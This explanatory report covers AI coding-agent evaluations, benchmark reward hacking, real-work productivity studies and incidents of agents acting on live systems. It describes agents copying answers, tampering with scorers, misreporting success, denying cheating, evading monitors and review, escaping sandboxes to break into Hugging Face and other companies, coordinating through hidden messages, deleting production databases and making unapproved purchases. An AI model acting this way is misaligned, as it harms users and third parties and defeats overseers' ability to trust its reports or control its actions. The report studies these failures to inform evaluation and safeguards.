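Loopholes in the instructions are harder to classify. In one security test, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server stop responding, but it flooded the server with data instead. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, lists this as an example of cheating. Its parent agency, NIST, explains that a result is invalid when the agent violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not it broke a written rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong.

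Outside a test, looking up an existing fix may be sensible, since a developer usually wants the agent to find it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain accepts that some benchmarks should let agents use the web and the project's history, because using them well is part of the job.

### How training can reward it

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program runs tests on each attempt, and training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely. The program checks only whether the tests passed, so if the agent passed by copying the answer, training makes copying more likely.

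Developers have caught their own models cheating. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, reports that models retrieved fixes from project histories and copied working code from elsewhere on the machine. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump, and the company soon found the exploit responsible.

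Models may keep looking for such shortcuts even where none exist. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave coding models 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects, after removing all later changes and cutting off the internet. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled and mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui concludes that the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the experiment did not compare models trained with and without such leaks.

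### The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

METR has a language model read an agent's runs and flag suspicious ones, which people then review. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples from other models. METR rescored the 14 runs as failures, which lowered the 50% horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

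Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested with its usual scaffold. In one task, it used preliminary submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it got hold of hidden code that described the expected answer. This time, the treatment of cheating changed the horizon by a factor of more than 20:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
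|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that Sol would have failed all of those tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours is too low if it could have solved some of them honestly. Counting the runs as successes assumes that Sol would have solved all of them.

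Leaving out the runs in which Sol cheated assumes that, without cheating, it would have done as well in them as in its honest runs on tasks of similar length. If agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, as Gui's results suggest, this method removes many runs that would have failed and makes the estimated horizon too long.

Excluding the cheating runs also removes the data that METR most needs, because a strong model's 50% horizon depends mainly on the long tasks. Without those runs, METR had no results for several of the long tasks, so very different curves fitted the remaining data about equally well. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, although no task in the suite takes a person longer than 30 hours.

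METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Copied fixes on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro gives some idea of how often agents cheat on tasks they could have solved. Its original test environment contained each project's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. Agents with internet access could also find the fix online.

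Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful runs, according to the audit, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix, mostly from the web, instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked the routes used to retrieve fixes, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

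Copied fixes account for about 55 of Opus 4.8's original 87 points, yet it lost only 14 points without them, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result for another leading model, which had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 (68%) of them.

Counting every copied solution as a failure would therefore badly underestimate what these agents can do. Sol's 11.3 hours may be far too low for the same reason. But METR's longest tasks are much harder than most bug fixes, so Sol may have been unable to solve many of the tasks on which it cheated.

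The effect of the leak varies a lot between tests of the same model. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing the later history cut Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%. Jain also blocked web access, which should have had a larger effect, but the score fell by less than one point. The prompts may explain the difference. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17 points higher with the leak than without it when the prompt told it to inspect the project's history. Jain also saw more attempts to cheat when the prompt told agents to keep working without stopping.

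Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index in June 2026, citing copying as the reason. The change moved GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on the SWE-Bench Pro part of the index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other parts.

However, copying probably explains only some of the change in ranking. Jain tested both models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, at the highest reasoning settings used for each. Closing the two routes cut Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 from 13 points to 8. DeepSWE also has different tasks, which may suit GPT-5.5 better.

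The strongest models can now score well without the leak. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repairs or removes faulty tasks, deletes the fixes from the project histories and blocks the internet. It also grades each change on a fresh copy of the system, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with the machine it worked on. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks.

### Gray Swan's comparison of models

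Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the tracker's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

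| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, small differences could be due to chance. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is just below the rate of the best Gemini 4 model. The difference between 4% and 60% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest, but it pays for the public tests itself.

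Even the low rates matter. In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for almost 0% because agents get such chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheats at 4.1% of independent opportunities has a 57% chance of cheating at least once in 20. At 0.8%, the chance is 15%.

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do well on this test, but stronger models do not generally cheat less. Jain found that copying increased sharply from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, while GPT models showed no similar rise. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found no clear relationship between ability and cheating. How a company trains its models probably matters more.

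### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

A model that behaves the same way in two evaluations can have a high cheating rate in one and a low rate in the other, because evaluators count different things as cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), for example, tests 13 models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.

| Evaluator | Setting | What counts as cheating |
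|---|---|---|
| METR | Software tasks of up to 30 hours | Clear cheating that makes a run appear successful |
| Jain | Old bugs with published fixes | Retrieving the known fix |
| Artificial Analysis | Coding and command-line tasks | Cheating in an attempt that would otherwise have passed |
| Gui | Hard tasks with the answers removed | Searching for the answer, even without success |
| AISI | Cybersecurity tests | Any attempt at a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut |
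| Thaman | Tasks with built-in shortcuts | Using a shortcut instead of doing the work |
| Gray Swan | Scenarios with a chance to cheat | Fooling the scorer, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary |

Gui counts an agent as cheating if it searches for a published answer, finds nothing and then solves the task, but Artificial Analysis does not. CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes, so the two definitions can produce very different cheating rates. Artificial Analysis warns against comparing rates even between two benchmarks in its own index.

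Evaluators also differ in how much cheating they catch. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model detected clear cases very well and that extra hidden tests added little. AISI also used a language model as a monitor and detected cheating attempts by every model it tested, but it treats its rates as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that models disavowed cheating when asked. In AISI's 2026 tests, models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, and when it did, the agent sometimes went ahead anyway. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*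 notes that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out.

### Does cheating in tests predict behaviour at work?

GPT-5.6 Sol provides some evidence that models that cheat in tests also misbehave more in ordinary work, though this rests on one comparison with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Sol cheated more than any other model in METR's tests. Before releasing it, OpenAI gave it real coding tasks from the company's own employees. In about 1 in 400, Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service or making up research results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that this happened far more often than with GPT-5.5.

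Similar behaviour occurs in real use, outside benchmarks. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring or review in about 2% as well, and the two groups may overlap. Some agents merged changes without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved them. The study does not show that a model's test score predicts how often its users will encounter this behaviour.

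Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this effect. A model that cheats in tests may therefore behave badly elsewhere, but this seems to depend on what else it learned with the cheating.

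There are also good reasons not to apply cheating rates from tests to ordinary work. Rogero cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one benchmark, far higher than the rates in real coding sessions. Benchmarks often combine very hard tasks with an automatic scorer and a published answer, whereas most requests at work are easier and have no hidden answer to find. Looking up an existing fix, the main form of cheating on SWE-Bench Pro, would often be the right thing to do at work.

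Some real tasks are impossible, however, and agents may behave worst when they have no honest way to succeed. AISI once set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The agent being tested ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

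A low cheating rate does not prove that a model behaves well, partly because the model may recognise that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's tracker, but in OpenAI's own tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from its reports. A user who relies on those reports could believe that unfinished work is complete.

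## How do agents perform on real work?

The most direct way to test whether an agent is useful is to give it work that somebody needs done. Answer.AI, a company that regularly tries out AI tools for developers, used Devin for a month and published its findings in January 2025, soon after Devin became generally available. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists 20 tasks, and the people who had asked for the work judged the results.

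| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a new project | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing existing code | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin's first success was copying data from a Notion database into a Google Sheet. It read the documentation for both services and told the user which menus to click to give it access. The job took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the user's time.

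Other tasks went badly in several ways. One was impossible because Railway, a hosting service, does not let users run several applications in a single deployment. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that Railway does not have. Some results only looked right. When the user tried to modify a colour theme that Devin had made for a web page, they found that all the colours came from the default theme. One team member spent several hours trying to get a feature working with Devin, gave up, and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes.

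Husain and colleagues complained most that they couldn't predict which tasks Devin would complete, since it also failed at tasks that resembled its early successes. Devin succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code, which may reflect a pattern. But if all 20 tasks had been equally hard, there would still have been about a 14% chance that all three successes fell outside those nine.

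Devin succeeded on three of 20 tasks, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. The tasks were also unusual, because at least three of the five changes to existing code involved nbdev, a tool for writing software in notebooks. Nbdev is central to Answer.AI's work, and Devin never learned to use it.

*Hands-on Experience with Devin* (2025), by a Stanford researcher who also used Devin for a month, attributes many of these failures to poor communication and planning, and to agents losing track of their situation. The researcher recommends that users and agents work together, and found in experiments that users preferred the results of collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous ones in 66% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the task. Answer.AI reached a similar conclusion and went back to tools in which the developer directs each step, such as Cursor, a code editor with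 a built-in AI agent.

Cognition has since rebuilt Devin around much stronger models, so the 15% success rate doesn't show how well the current product performs. The complaint about predictability remains more relevant, because even the most successful agent in the Princeton tests could barely distinguish its successes from its failures.

### Do agents save developers time?

Answer.AI could not measure how long most of its tasks would have taken without Devin. METR designed a randomised trial to make that comparison for AI coding tools in general, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The trial worked as follows:

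1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
3. The developer did the work, submitted a pull request and made any changes the reviewer wanted.
4. The developer reported the total time. Screen recordings let the researchers check whether people had followed the rules.

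Defining the tasks before the coin toss prevents the common error of measuring work by lines of code or pull requests, as some earlier studies did. AI can increase both without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code.

The developers completed 246 tasks, and took 19% longer on those where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning predicted even larger cuts, of 39% and 38%.

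Checking and correcting the AI's work probably caused some of the delay. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also knew their projects extremely well, so the AI could help them less, and it slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five, but warn that the evidence for each is only suggestive.

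The trial is weak evidence about today's agents, because developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet and supervised the work closely. Becker and colleagues also point out that AI might save a lot of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code. The gap between what developers believed and what happened is the more lasting result, because it gives good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much time their agents save.

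METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

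Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because the second trial lost many of the people and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

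A reanalysis of the data gives this explanation some support. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% overall, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers were holding back tasks of this kind.

Other problems make the size of the benefit even harder to judge. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers too. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Agents also make time harder to measure. If a developer works on one task while an agent runs on another, it is unclear how many minutes to count for each.

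METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially. That is probably right, but the conclusion depends more on METR's interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measured times. METR is considering new designs, including shorter experiments with higher pay and experiments that give every developer the same tasks.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

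Agents save time only if people can use what they produce. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the main analysis covered only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

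The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, for example, METR reports 50%.

METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes already includes this adjustment. On average, the models' scores were 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests. Some rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the change broke other code or did not fix the reported problem.

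The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human solutions. The true acceptance rate for human solutions could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. An unadjusted 34% would become 63% if the rate were 54%, and 43% if it were 80%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human solutions, which would make the models look worse by comparison. But METR removed leftover debugging files from the AI changes and told reviewers not to require new tests, which made the models look better.

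An agent whose change was rejected might still have been able to produce an acceptable one. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a pull request after review. Devin now revises its changes in response to a reviewing agent, which may catch some of the same faults. METR expects that better prompts and scaffolds could fix many of the problems. It presents the study as a warning against assuming that an agent that scores 60% on a benchmark can resolve 60% of real issues.

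### What a merge rate leaves out

A company could avoid hypothetical reviews by counting how many of an agent's pull requests its engineers merge. But people choose which tasks to give the agent, so this count would have the same selection problem that spoiled METR's second trial.

An agent's merge rate depends on the tasks it is given as well as on its ability. If engineers would merge an agent's work on 90% of small fixes and 40% of new features, a team that assigns it 90 fixes and 10 features will merge 85 of the 100 changes. A team that assigns it 30 fixes and 70 features will merge 55. Comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that the first team had a much better agent. The rate can also fall as an agent improves, if its users start to trust it with harder work.

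Merge rates can also overstate how well an agent did. If a developer abandons an attempt before it becomes a pull request, the failure isn't counted. A merged change counts as a success for the agent even if an engineer rewrote most of it, or if it has a bug that nobody notices until a month later. Comparing merge rates for Devin, Codex and Claude Code would therefore partly compare their users, unless the users had assigned tasks to the agents at random.

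### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index gives every agent the same paid projects, so users' choices cannot affect the comparison. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed, most of them obtained through Upwork. They include animation, architecture, product design, audio editing and data analysis. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 230 of the projects remain private, which should limit contamination.

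The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. People then grade it:

1. A grader studies the brief, the files and the freelancer's own work.
2. The grader opens the agent's files and compares them with the freelancer's, taking about 11 minutes on average.
3. The grader decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's.
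4. Two more graders do the same independently, and the majority decides.

The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists first, but an agent could satisfy every item and still produce work that no client would pay for.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic. Across all agents, about 18% of submissions contained corrupt or empty files and 36% were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

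By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. With 240 projects, the 95% interval around 41.3% is about 35% to 48%, so Fable 5.2's lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

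Better models explain only part of the rise. In the July tests, agents had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The original tests used simpler scaffolds. The later jump from 15.8% to 41.3% is probably due more to the model, since Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 scored so differently within the same month's results.

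### How far to trust the grading

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but almost every project failed, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the projects would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also checked every success by hand, which is better evidence that the early passes were real. They expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, so agreement matters more now that around 40% of projects pass.

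Human graders are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an agent. It adjusted the agent to match the human results for four older models, then tested it on two newer ones. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track progress but not measure how much of the work is acceptable.

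One project shows why the judge was too generous. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and current agents are weak at using such programs. Any company that plans to use one agent to check another's work could have the same problem.

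### What 41% means

The 41.3% applies only to projects like those in the index. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting for results, as well as some types of programming. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* reports that agents do best at audio, images, reports and collecting data. They do worst when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side.

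According to the same article, the Center for AI Safety claims that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The doubling fits the figures so far, since 2.5% doubled four times is 40%. But the claim about remote work is a forecast, and the score can double only once more without passing 100%.

METR measures time horizons on software tasks, where agents do worse as the tasks get longer. In the index's July results, however, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with project length. Agents can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. A client therefore cannot make an agent's work reliable just by giving it shorter projects.

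The 59% that failed may matter more to a client than the 41% that succeeded. A success rate does not show which results will be good, so someone still has to inspect every one.

Another test of the newest models had less favourable results. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch AI is a single research organisation, and its standard may be higher than that of a client buying a $200 project. The two results are compatible if the newest agents can often do acceptable freelance work but can't yet replace an employee.

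### What company figures show

Figures from companies that sell or use Devin look much better than most of these test results. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation*, Cognition says Devin wrote 89% of the company's code by May 2026, up from 13% in December 2025. The figure probably refers to newly written code, because Devin's share of the whole codebase could have risen that much only if the codebase had grown about eightfold in five months or engineers had deleted a lot of old code.

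Taken that way, the 89% means that Devin wrote about eight lines for every line by anyone else. AI code is often longer than it needs to be. In METR's first trial, developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, according to Kwa (2026). If Devin's code is 1.8 times as long as a person's would be for the same work, near the middle of that range, Devin still did about 82% of the work that the code represents, so extra length explains only part of the 89%.

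Devin's 89% share of the code written at Cognition doesn't show how often it completes a task successfully. An agent that failed at three tasks out of four could still write 89% of a company's code if the engineers discarded the failures and tried again. The figure also leaves out the time people spent planning the work, reviewing it and asking for corrections. And Cognition is about the most favourable customer Devin could have, because its engineers built the agent and know which tasks to give it.

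More code also means a smaller gain in useful work than the volume suggests. Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined a report from Anthropic that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In Kwa's simplest model, if coding used to take a share β of a researcher's time and AI does not speed up the rest, then M times as much code raises total output by a factor of

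U = M^β

With β at one half and M at 8, output rises by a factor of 2.8, because the other half of the job limits the researcher. Allowing for longer code lowers this to about 2. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, such as a diagram of a project's tasks that wouldn't have been worth drawing by hand. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. The estimate concerns Anthropic, but the same reasoning applies to Cognition's 89%.

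Citigroup's figures are more independent because they come from a customer. Shao reports that the bank's chief executive, Jane Fraser, told investors in October 2026 that 14,000 of its engineers use Devin. Fraser said that Devin had made the bank's own development more efficient, and that as a result the bank had brought work in-house and cut spending on technology suppliers by 30% in a year.

A bank probably would not give a useless tool to 14,000 engineers, so this is reasonable evidence that Devin is worth having, but weak evidence of how much it saves. When a bank moves work from suppliers to its own staff, its supplier bill falls even if the work costs no less overall, and the 30% does not include what the bank pays its engineers or Cognition. The number of users also does not show how often Devin succeeds, because Citigroup could benefit from an agent that fails often if its engineers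 catch the failures easily enough.

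## What goes wrong when agents act on live systems?

An agent that acts directly on a production system, the version customers use, can do harm before an engineer has the chance to review and reject its changes, as they could with a pull request. In several of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the agent had access its task did not require, and the only safeguard was a written instruction.

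### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was running a 12-day experiment with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to show every proposed change before making it, according to SFist (2025), and had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The agent was working on the development version, but it also had access to the production database and deleted the data there.

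The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and that the rollback worked. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's later explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and reports that it rated the disaster at 95 out of 100. Such statements are poor evidence of why an agent did something, because the model writes them afterwards in reply to the user's questions, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

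Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion should never have been possible. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's changes included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code. The separation matters most because it protects the production database even when the agent ignores its instructions.

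A similar accident happened nine months later with a different agent at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the case on X. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a password or key. According to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, it found another access key elsewhere in the system and used it to send a deletion command to Railway, PocketOS's hosting service.

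The command erased the production database in nine seconds. Railway stored the latest backups in the same place, so they were lost too. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that the newest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Those rules were in its instructions, but Railway's system didn't require confirmation or limit what the key could do. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". This is one side's account, but the conclusion also fits the Replit case.

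### A purchase without approval

In 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery, and gave it an address and logins for grocery services. Although Operator had a safeguard for purchases, it bought the eggs instead of just finding them. The order cost $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

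When OpenAI launched Operator, it said the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. It described this as part of Operator's training, so the check apparently depended on the model recognising that an action was significant. After the purchase, OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". A program that blocks every payment until the user approves it would not depend on the model in this way.

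Users can also approve more than they intend. In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling and sent the buyer Robb's pickup address. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that Robb had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but had expected it to check with him before accepting an offer. Meta promised to make the permission request clearer.

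### Tests that reached other companies

The most serious cases of 2026 began as safety tests. In July, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents escaped by exploiting flaws in that service. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers. They took control of at least one server there and obtained some private data.

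Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and began dividing up the work. They were mostly stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents had already got the expected answer by cheating, but they reasoned that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had found it. It did not, so continuing the break-in gained them nothing.

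Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, although one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. The company had left several protections out of these tests, including the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The monitors it had in early July might not have done as well, since the company has improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

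The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and asked them to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the machines connected to the internet.

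In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but later concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines' date was 2026. In the sixth run, an internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

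Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model pursues the wrong goals. The false statement in the prompt supports this view but does not fully excuse Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real but never stopped for that reason. Checking the network connections beforehand or monitoring the runs live could have prevented the harm, whatever the models concluded.

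### Sorting failures into types

To find out which failures are common, researchers read many trajectories and label what went wrong in each. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used set of labels for teams of agents. Its developers studied seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks in 2025. Six expert annotators took part, and the developers revised the definitions until the annotators applied them in the same way. The result was 14 types of failure in three categories:

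- **Specification issues** arise from how people set up the task and the agents' roles, or from an agent not following that set-up. Examples are repeating a finished step and losing track of the earlier conversation. These made up a little over 40% of the failures.
- **Misalignment between agents** covers breakdowns in working together, such as ignoring what another agent has reported. It accounted for about a third.
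- **Task verification** covers missing or faulty checks on the result, and accounted for a little over a fifth.

The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means that they agreed 94% of the time. This is high, but these annotators had worked on the definitions together, and newcomers might agree less.

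*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a newer taxonomy and measures agreement as the number of labels both annotators chose divided by the number either chose. Agreement was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones. The study also found that the main problem is often that agents don't correct the first mistake, even after another agent has supplied the right answer. Zhao and colleagues saw much the same in single coding agents, which often failed after ignoring a warning.

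Language models now do much of the labelling of why agents fail, and their labels are less reliable when a failure has several possible causes. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave several models the same final answers from failed runs, along with the correct answers, and the models identified different causes. The share of failures that a taxonomy attributes to each cause can therefore depend on who or what assigned the labels.

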